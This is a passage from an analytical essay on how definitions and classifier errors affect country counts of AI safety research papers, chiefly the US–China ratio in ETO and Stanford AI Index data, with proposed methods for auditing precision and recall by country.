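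Adding privacy, again assuming no overlap, would lower the 2024 ratio to 1.04. Adding cybersecurity would lower it to 0.89, and adding adversarial machine learning would lower it to 0.82. In the last two cases, China would stay slightly ahead even if half of each country's papers on the added topic already counted as safety research.

Growth was surely less steady than this, and ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be incomplete. Still, the definition probably didn't change which country led over all six years, though it may well change which one leads now.

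### Protecting people's data

The arithmetic doesn't show which of these papers belong in a safety count. The main argument for including privacy papers is that building AI systems often requires large amounts of personal data, and leaks or misuse of that data can harm people. That is enough to include them under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, which covers all harms from developing or deploying AI.

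However, much privacy research has little to do with how an AI system behaves. Hospitals that train a diagnostic model without pooling their records are controlling who can see those records, a problem they would also face if they were compiling ordinary statistics. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a messaging app that encrypts conversations and tells users how to keep their data out of language model training. The encryption protects users from eavesdroppers whether or not anyone trains a model.

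Research on leaks from a finished model has a stronger case for counting as AI safety research, since the leaks happen while the system is in use, but ETO's privacy topic doesn't separate it from other privacy research. ETO labels a paper "AI + [subject]" if it classifies the paper as AI research and also assigns it the subject, which usually means the subject is among the paper's three best matches. ETO calls this a liberal standard and acknowledges that it tends to raise the totals. Under this rule, a paper on using AI to spot data leaks in company email could count alongside one on stopping a chatbot from leaking data.

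Most privacy papers should probably stay out of a safety count. In the Nanjing University review of trustworthy AI, seven of 76 privacy papers, about a tenth, were about protecting a trained model or its answers. If a tenth of the papers on ETO's privacy topic qualified in each country, and none were already in the safety count, the American lead would fall from a ratio of 1.75 to 1.72. Including the whole topic would reduce the lead much more, mainly by adding research on how to handle data.

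### Protecting AI systems from attack

Of the four topics, research on attacks against AI systems has the strongest case for being counted as AI safety. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign puts people at the junction in the same danger whether someone put it there maliciously or carelessly. Some researchers would assign the malicious case to AI security and the careless one to AI safety, but engineers would have to fix the same weakness in both. ETO's definition covers both cases because it includes robustness to hostile inputs.

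The field also includes some work with a weaker claim. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the American standards agency's work in this area, defines adversarial machine learning as extracting information about how a system behaves, manipulating its inputs to get a preferred outcome, or both. Manipulating inputs is usually a safety problem, but extracting information may not be. If a company copies a rival's fraud detection model by sending it thousands of queries, the rival loses money but the public is no less safe. (Theft of a very capable model is harder to dismiss, because the thief could remove its safeguards.)

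*Adversarial machine learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals. A bibliometric study could sort papers by the same criterion, counting those on attacks that make a system misbehave or expose personal data and excluding those on ordinary commercial theft.

By this standard, most research on attacks should already be in ETO's safety count. Yet China has 8,984 adversarial papers and only 6,772 safety papers, so at least 2,212 of the adversarial papers must lack the safety label. The number would be that low only if every Chinese safety paper were about attacks, but the label also covers explainability, bias and many other topics. If a third of China's safety papers were about attacks, about 6,700 of its adversarial papers would be outside the safety count.

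Either ETO's safety classifier misses a lot of research on attacks, or the adversarial label includes many papers that aren't about attacks, or both.

### Does the adversarial label include image generators?

Papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the obvious candidates for being wrongly counted as AI safety research. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fake images, for example, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" describes this contest, not an attack on the system. A paper on using a GAN to sharpen satellite photographs would normally have nothing to do with AI safety.

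ETO has dedicated classifiers for AI safety, cybersecurity and several other subjects, but its documentation doesn't list one for adversarial machine learning. That label most likely comes from ETO's field-of-study system, which scores how closely a paper's text resembles a description of each field. According to Aiken and colleagues, the descriptions come from Wikipedia and the sources it cites, and each paper gets its three best-matching fields at each level. A paper's narrow fields must fall within the broad fields it has already matched.

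This method ranks fields against one another, so a paper can receive a label that fits poorly because the alternatives fit even worse. GAN papers also share some vocabulary with papers on attacks, including the word "adversarial". ETO describes the system as reliable in aggregate but says it sometimes gives questionable results for individual papers. ETO doesn't say how the label applies to GAN papers.

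Two of ETO's figures fit the suspicion that many papers labelled adversarial machine learning are about GANs. American output under that label fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024. This would be surprising if the label mainly covered attacks, because chatbots gave researchers a lot to attack late in that period. It would be less surprising if the suspicion were right, because GANs were very popular in 2019 and have since lost ground to other image generators. Nvidia's 32 papers also average 239 citations each, more than twice the average of any other company on the list, and its researchers are well known for GANs that generate realistic faces. Neither figure is proof, and reading a few hundred of the papers would be a much better test.

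If a quarter of the Chinese adversarial papers were about GANs, the minimum number of missing safety papers would fall from 2,212 to zero. If half of each country's adversarial papers were about GANs and none of the other half were already in the safety count, adding that other half would give a ratio of 1.32 instead of 1.14.

GANs also make it harder to interpret the scenarios in which China leads. If a study added the whole adversarial topic to its safety count, China would overtake the United States only if the United States had at least 2,138 more papers than China labeled as both safety and adversarial. For example, if 20% of Chinese adversarial papers were already in the safety count, about 65% of American ones would have to be. The difference could be that large if China's adversarial papers were mostly about GANs and America's were mostly about attacks, but then much of China's apparent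 lead in safety research would consist of papers on generating images.

Aiken and colleagues describe open datasets that list each paper's topic labels and best-matching fields. If these include the adversarial field, anyone could count the papers in each country that have both labels instead of guessing at the overlap.

### Using AI to defend computer networks

A program that detects intruders in a hospital's network uses AI to address a problem that would exist without AI. ETO ordinarily excludes such work, which seems right for most of it. In ETO's cyber defence topic, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, has published more papers than any other company (44), presumably mainly to protect the power supply.

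A paper on detecting break-ins by AI agents can count as AI safety research because attackers now use AI, and better defences reduce the harm from its misuse. Concordia AI counts some work on cyberattacks for a similar reason. But this doesn't justify counting every paper on detecting malware, just as vaccine research doesn't become AI safety research because someone might use AI to design a virus.

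Including cyber defence would change India's count far more than America's or China's. India has the most cyber defence papers, with 4,162, ahead of China with 2,852 and the United States with 2,370. In AI safety, India has only 2,327 papers, slightly fewer than Germany and the United Kingdom. If no paper belongs to both topics, adding cyber defence would raise India's total to 6,489, nearly three times as many, and put it in third place. Adding the whole cybersecurity topic would raise the total to 11,508, almost as many papers as the United States now has in AI safety.

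ETO's cybersecurity topic is the hardest of the four to justify adding. Its classifier was trained on arXiv's subject tags, and arXiv's security category can include both attacks on chatbots and ordinary network protection. The topic therefore probably mixes research that ETO already counts as safety with research that hardly anyone would count. The ratio of 1.24 is calculated correctly, but it wouldn't match any sensible definition of AI safety.

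### Fairness in the Stanford AI Index

ETO's safety count already includes work on reducing unwanted bias, so the question for fairness is how each country's count would change if a narrower study excluded that work. None of the eleven new Almanac topics covers fairness. The closest country figures come from Stanford HAI, which counts "responsible AI" papers at the AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES conferences.

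According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI searched for papers by keyword and then checked the matches. People reviewed the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest using their titles and abstracts. The fairness keywords include "group fairness", "unfair", "justice" and "discrimination". In machine learning, "discrimination" can also mean telling two classes of data apart, so the fairness count depends on how well the checks worked. The security keywords include "safety" and "red teaming" as well as "fraud detection" and "threat detection", so this category mixes work on making AI safe with work on using AI for protection.

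The search probably also misses some relevant papers. It counted only 67% of the papers at FAccT in 2025 as responsible AI, although the conference is about fairness, accountability and transparency. Roytburg and Miller's method kept 91% of the FAccT papers in their collection.

| Papers at the six conferences | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 408 | 462 |
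| Transparency and explainability | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 186 | 248 |
| **All responsible AI papers** | **1,278** | **1,521** |
| With US authors | 788 | 394 |
| With Chinese authors | 322 | 812 |

The counts for the four subjects add up to more than the total because a paper can belong to several subjects. Stanford HAI doesn't break the subjects down by country, so the table can't show whether fairness papers make up a larger share of America's output than of China's.

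The number of fairness papers limits how much removing them could change the ranking. In 2024 the United States led China by 466 papers, and there were only 408 fairness papers, so removing them could not have reversed the order. In 2025 China led by 418 papers. Removing that year's 462 fairness papers would erase the lead only if nearly all of them had Chinese authors and no American ones.

Fairness's share of the subject labels barely changed, from 28% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, so it doesn't explain why the two countries changed places either.

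The American count fell by exactly half in a year when the world total rose by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal between the United States and China sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. That may be right, but a change in Stanford HAI's methods at about the same time may also have contributed. For its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), people checked all the papers that the keywords found. The 2026 edition used a language model for most of the checking but kept the same world totals for earlier years, so the new procedure probably affected only the 2025 papers.

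The country figures for 2024 also changed between editions. The American count rose from 669 to 788 and the Chinese count from 268 to 322, while the world total stayed at 1,278. Stanford HAI evidently credited more of the same papers to each country. (It also lists Hong Kong separately, with 98 papers in 2025, whereas ETO includes at least some Hong Kong universities under China.)

In Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, the United States had 3,158 responsible AI papers for 2019 to 2024 and China had 1,100, a ratio of 2.87. ETO's ratio for safety papers over the same years is 1.75. Stanford HAI's definition includes more work on fairness, which might have raised its ratio, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the definition also includes privacy and cybersecurity, where China leads in the Almanac. Stanford HAI's choice of six selective conferences probably matters more than these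 differences in topic.

The evidence on fairness and country counts is therefore thin. What removing it would do to ETO's ratio depends only on the share of each country's safety papers that are about fairness:

new ratio = 1.75 × (1 − US fairness share) ÷ (1 − Chinese fairness share)

Excluding fairness papers would leave the ratio of American to Chinese safety papers unchanged if they made up the same share of each country's total. If they made up 20% of American safety papers and 10% of Chinese ones, the ratio would fall to 1.55. Even if China had no fairness papers, they would have to make up about 43% of American safety papers for their exclusion to eliminate the American lead. Americans may well do relatively more fairness research, since much of it deals with American racial categories and discrimination law, but neither organisation publishes the figures needed to check.

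### Should fairness papers count?

Research on reducing bias in a particular system belongs in a broad safety count. Stanford HAI gives the example of a bank that checks whether its credit-scoring model has different approval and error rates for different groups, then corrects any disparities before using the model. If the bank skipped this step, the model could directly harm people in normal use, much as a faulty medical device could.

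Disagreement about what makes a system fair doesn't make the harm from unfair systems less real, but it is a reason to say which measure a paper used. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a useful model generally can't give both groups the same approval rate and the same error rates, so the bank has to choose. Safety engineers also make contested choices, such as how many false alarms to accept from a smoke detector, so the disagreement doesn't by itself rule out counting fairness papers as safety research.

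A better objection is that a single total hides conflicts between the subjects it combines. Stanford HAI reports that gains in privacy can reduce fairness. Suppose a bank adds noise to its training data to protect customers, and its model then makes more mistakes about a small minority group. If the count included both privacy and fairness, a paper on the method and a paper on the harm to that group would each add one to the same total.

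## Can classification errors favour one country?

Even if everyone agreed on which topics to include, a count could still favour one country. If a classifier misses more Chinese safety papers than American ones, China will seem to do less safety research than it does. The size of the effect depends on the classifier's accuracy for each country:

reported count = true count × recall ÷ precision

Dividing the American count by the Chinese one gives:

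reported ratio = true ratio × (US recall ÷ Chinese recall) × (Chinese precision ÷ US precision)

If a classifier has the same recall for both countries and the same precision for both, its errors cancel out in the ratio of their paper counts. For example, a classifier with equal precision for both countries would still give the right ratio if it missed half of each country's safety papers.

Suppose the United States really has 14,400 safety papers and China has 10,000, a ratio of 1.44. Suppose also that a classifier's precision is 0.75 for both countries, but its recall is 0.85 for American papers and 0.70 for Chinese ones. The classifier would count 14,400 × 0.85 ÷ 0.75 = 16,320 American papers and 10,000 × 0.70 ÷ 0.75 = 9,333 Chinese ones, a ratio of 1.75.

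ETO's reported ratio for 2019 to 2024 is also 1.75. The table shows what the true ratio would be under different invented error rates:

| US recall | Chinese recall | US precision | Chinese precision | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 1.75 |
| 85% | 70% | 75% | 75% | 1.44 |
| 70% | 85% | 75% | 75% | 2.12 |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 85% | 49% | 75% | 75% | 1.01 |

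As the last row shows, recall would have to differ enormously to account for the whole American lead.

### An even-handed classifier can still distort the ratio

Precision can differ between countries even if the classifier treats every paper the same way, because precision depends on how common safety papers are. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety papers made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese ones in ETO's first figures.

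Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the papers that aren't about safety, whichever country they come from. (A rate of about 0.55% would match ETO's published precision if that precision holds across its corpus.) It flags 500 of every 10,000 American AI papers, and about 47 of those are mistakes, so precision is 91%. It flags 100 of every 10,000 Chinese AI papers, and about 50 of those are mistakes, so precision is only 50%. If recall is equal for both countries, the true ratio of American to Chinese safety papers would be about 1.8 times the reported ratio.

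The 1% is a rounded figure, and Chinese safety research has grown quickly since 2021, so the effect today is probably smaller. But it favours China, so an American classifier does not necessarily favour the United States.

### Why recall might differ

Vocabulary is the most obvious reason that classification errors could favour one country. ETO trained its safety classifier partly with rules that match English words and phrases, so it may miss a paper if a Chinese researcher translates a standard term in an unexpected way.

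Missing abstracts could matter more. In ETO's corpus, 68% of articles have an English title but only 41% have an English abstract, mainly because about half have no available abstract in any language. Another 9% have an abstract in a foreign language, and cost has kept ETO from translating all of these. A Chinese journal article with only an English title can enter the count, but the classifier may have just ten words of input. If this happens more often with Chinese papers than American ones, recall will be lower for China. ETO doesn't publish the share of papers with abstracts for each country.

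The model that first picks out AI papers may also classify American research more accurately. It was trained on arXiv papers, and Schoeberl and colleagues found that 25% of arXiv papers had an American affiliation and 9% a Chinese one. In CSET's whole corpus at the time, which still included a large database of Chinese journals, the figures were 13% and 39%. These shares are rough because the country was unknown for 35% of the arXiv papers.

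The people who labelled ETO's examples all worked at an American research centre. They may have recognised safety problems more readily in papers that used terms familiar from American debates, such as racial bias in lending.

Precision could differ for similar reasons. If Chinese researchers write more papers on using AI to make mines or building sites safer, the classifier could mislabel more Chinese papers as AI safety research, which would inflate China's count.

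### Has anyone measured accuracy by country?

ETO publishes one set of accuracy figures for all countries combined. No published test of an AI safety classifier seems to report precision and recall by country or language, so the best evidence comes from related problems.

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, show how much the error in a text-based measure can vary between countries. They had a language model rephrase abstracts from 2020 and identified the words typical of the rephrased versions. They then used those words to estimate how much AI-written text appeared in papers from 2021. The answer should have been almost none, because ChatGPT did not yet exist, but the average estimate was about 9% for the United States and between 0 and 1% for Russia.

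When Wu and Yao built a separate word list for each combination of country and field, the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points. But they were measuring writing style, and a safety classifier depends more on subject matter. For papers from 2025, the single word list overestimated AI use in both the United States and China, though by less in China. So even in their study, the error in comparing those two countries would be smaller than the contrast with Russia suggests.

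A closer parallel comes from patents. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on American patents and applied it to the English abstracts and claims of Chinese ones. They report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3% on American patents. They had no hand-labelled Chinese patents, so they checked instead that the Chinese patents flagged as AI cited American AI patents more, and were more similar to them in vocabulary, than the unflagged ones.

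Those checks would expose a classifier that flagged Chinese patents almost at random. They are a weak test of recall, because a classifier that missed every Chinese AI patent written in unusual English would still pass. Missing those patents would make the flagged ones look even more like American patents. Missed patents matter less for Fang and colleagues' totals than they would for ETO's. Fang and colleagues counted 183,302 AI patents granted by the Chinese patent office in 2023 and 48,197 granted by the American office, a gap that no likely difference in recall could reverse.

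Language may also affect how accurately papers are classified. Toney-Wails and Dunham (2022), in *Multi-label Classification of Scientific Research Documents Across Domains and Languages*, built English and Chinese versions of CSET's system for assigning papers to academic fields. The English version worked better. In the Chinese version, chemistry came out as similar to economics, and history as similar to physics. They had no hand-labelled papers in either language, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall.

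Adding papers written in Chinese could introduce a new imbalance. For AI research in general, Schoeberl and colleagues recommend using a classifier on English text and a keyword search on Chinese text, "favoring performance over methodological consistency". They didn't test the Chinese keywords, but on arXiv their English keywords missed far more AI papers than the classifier did. If the Chinese keywords do no better than the English ones, a count that combined the two methods would miss a much larger share of the papers written in Chinese than of those written in English.

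### Why did the American share fall from 40% to 21%?

A country's share can also change because the database changed, with no difference in how the classifier labels papers. ETO has released three sets of figures on AI safety papers, and they show how hard it is to tell these causes apart:

| | First release (2024) | Second release (2025) | Third release (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
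| Safety papers | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| US papers | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese papers | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | 6,772 |
| US–China ratio | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| US share of top-cited papers | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of top-cited papers | 20% | 18% | 16% |

(The approximate country counts come from multiplying ETO's rounded totals and shares. The total for the third release comes from dividing the American count by the American share.)

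Some of the fall in the American share is real. Within the third release, American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's top ten, while India's grew by 1,481%. The American share should therefore have fallen a little each time a new release dropped an old year and added a recent one.

But the change in the years covered can't explain most of the drop in the American share. Between the first two releases, the total rose by 15,000 papers and the American count by only about 1,500. If only the years had changed, and growth had been steady before 2023, Americans would have contributed to only about 15% of the papers from 2023, which is hard to believe after an average of 40% over the previous six years.

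The years alone can't explain the next step either, because the American count fell while American output was growing. ETO must have removed some older papers, stopped labelling them as safety research or stopped crediting them to the United States.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes two large changes to its data before the third release. ETO built a new system to identify the organisations and countries a paper's authors belong to. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warned that some publication counts had gone down as a result. If the old records had wrongly credited many papers to American organisations, the correction could explain much of the fall, but ETO doesn't say which countries lost papers.

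It also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. ETO found the loss "relatively uniform across regions and fields". If that holds for safety papers, the removal would have lowered every country's count but hardly changed their shares.

The fall from 40% to 30% has no documented cause. The only entry in the change log for ETO's database between the first two releases, dated December 2024, records only the addition of new subjects. In the second release, ETO commented that among top-cited papers, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans and that the difference might not be meaningful. But in ETO's own figures, the American share of those papers fell from 58% to 44% while the European share rose from 15% to 17%.

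None of this shows that the safety classifier became less accurate on American papers. ETO lists no retraining of it over this period. But some labels could have changed because the text given to the classifier changed. For example, if a paper's only abstract came from Web of Science, the classifier would have had to rely on the title once that abstract was no longer available.

China's figure stayed at 12%, but corrections could still have affected it by offsetting real growth. All three releases also require an English title or abstract, so every figure in the table omits research published only in Chinese.

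CSET's *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* advises treating findings from any single analysis as open to revision. ETO could follow that advice by recounting the papers from 2017 to 2022 in its current database. If the American share for those years were still near 40%, the later fall would be mostly real. If it were 25%, most of the difference would be due to changes in the data or labels.

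### How to test a count country by country

A study could measure each country's error rates directly:

1. Draw a random sample of AI papers from each country, some flagged as safety research and some not.
2. Remove the authors' names, affiliations and funding acknowledgements, and mix the papers together.
3. Have two people label each paper without knowing whether the classifier flagged it.
4. Calculate precision and recall separately for each country, then use them to correct its count.

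Hiding affiliations from coders removes the most obvious clue to a paper's country, although they will sometimes guess it from the paper's English or its data. Papers with authors in both countries should form a separate group, since they count towards both totals.

The number of flagged papers needed to estimate precision depends on the margin of error:

sample size = 1.96² × precision × (1 − precision) ÷ margin²

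To estimate a precision near 75% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, a study needs about 288 papers from each country (1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²). If precision turned out to be near 50%, it would need 384 from each.

With 288 papers from each country, the margin of error on the difference in precision would be about seven percentage points, so the study could miss a smaller gap. Even if it found identical precision for both countries, and recall was also equal, a reported ratio of 1.75 could correspond to a true ratio between about 1.6 and 1.9.

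Recall takes much more work to measure than precision. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) notes that studies of this kind typically test precision instead. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 Chinese AI papers, and 750 of the flagged papers are really about safety. If recall is 70%, it has missed about 320 other safety papers, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged papers would contain only about three of them.

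Sorting the unflagged papers first would be more efficient. A language model with a broad definition might divide the 99,000 into 4,000 that could be about safety and 95,000 that almost certainly aren't. If coders read 500 of the 4,000 and found 40 safety papers, the whole group would contain about 320, and recall would be 750 ÷ (750 + 320), or 70%.

Researchers would still have to check the large group. If they read 1,000 of its papers and found no safety research, up to 0.3% of the group, or 285 papers, could still be about safety, and recall could be as low as 55%. To get a narrower range, they would have to read several thousand papers from each country.

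Researchers could also use the same labels to test how much their results depend on the definition of AI safety. Coders could label each paper by topic, such as privacy, fairness, attacks on AI systems or loss of control, and the researchers could recount the papers under a broad definition, one limited to frontier AI, and others in between. For each country, they should publish the number of papers with each combination of labels to show how much the topics overlap.

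Research on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals shows why such a recount is worthwhile. In *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals*, Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki compared independent ways of finding papers on the goals and found that the choice of method could change how countries ranked. They traced this partly to different interpretations of the goals.

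### Using ETO's public labels

Outsiders can't download ETO's corpus because it contains licensed data. But ETO runs the same classifiers on OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, and publishes the results as a dataset, the Emerging Technology Overlay. Each AI paper has a true-or-false safety label, so a researcher could use OpenAlex's affiliations to draw samples of flagged and unflagged papers from each country. The labels don't include the classifier's confidence, which would have helped find borderline papers.

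ETO updates the overlay monthly, and the old versions could help explain the falling American share. One version dates from 25 December 2024, before ETO changed its affiliation records (CSET, 2024), and another from 25 May 2026, after the change (CSET, 2026). Comparing the same papers in the two versions would show how many had gained or lost the safety label, and whether American papers lost it more often. If hardly any labels had changed, affiliations or missing papers would be a more likely explanation for the fall. The comparison couldn't cover papers that were only in Web of Science.

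OpenAlex also has gaps, particularly for Chinese papers. *Beyond openness* (2025) examined about 1.5 million Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex and found that only 44% were linked to an institution. A sample drawn by country would leave out many Chinese papers, perhaps including those with the least English text. OpenAlex had the authors' affiliations as unprocessed text for 68% of the articles, so researchers could search that text to recover some of the missing papers.

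Language labels also need checking. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) estimated that OpenAlex had marked about 5.5 million Chinese articles as English. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found the same problem in a manual check, mostly among papers from before 2016. Many of these papers may have an English abstract but a Chinese text, so at least one coder should be able to read Chinese. The overlay records title and abstract languages separately, so a study could compare recall for Chinese papers with an English abstract to recall for those with only an English title.
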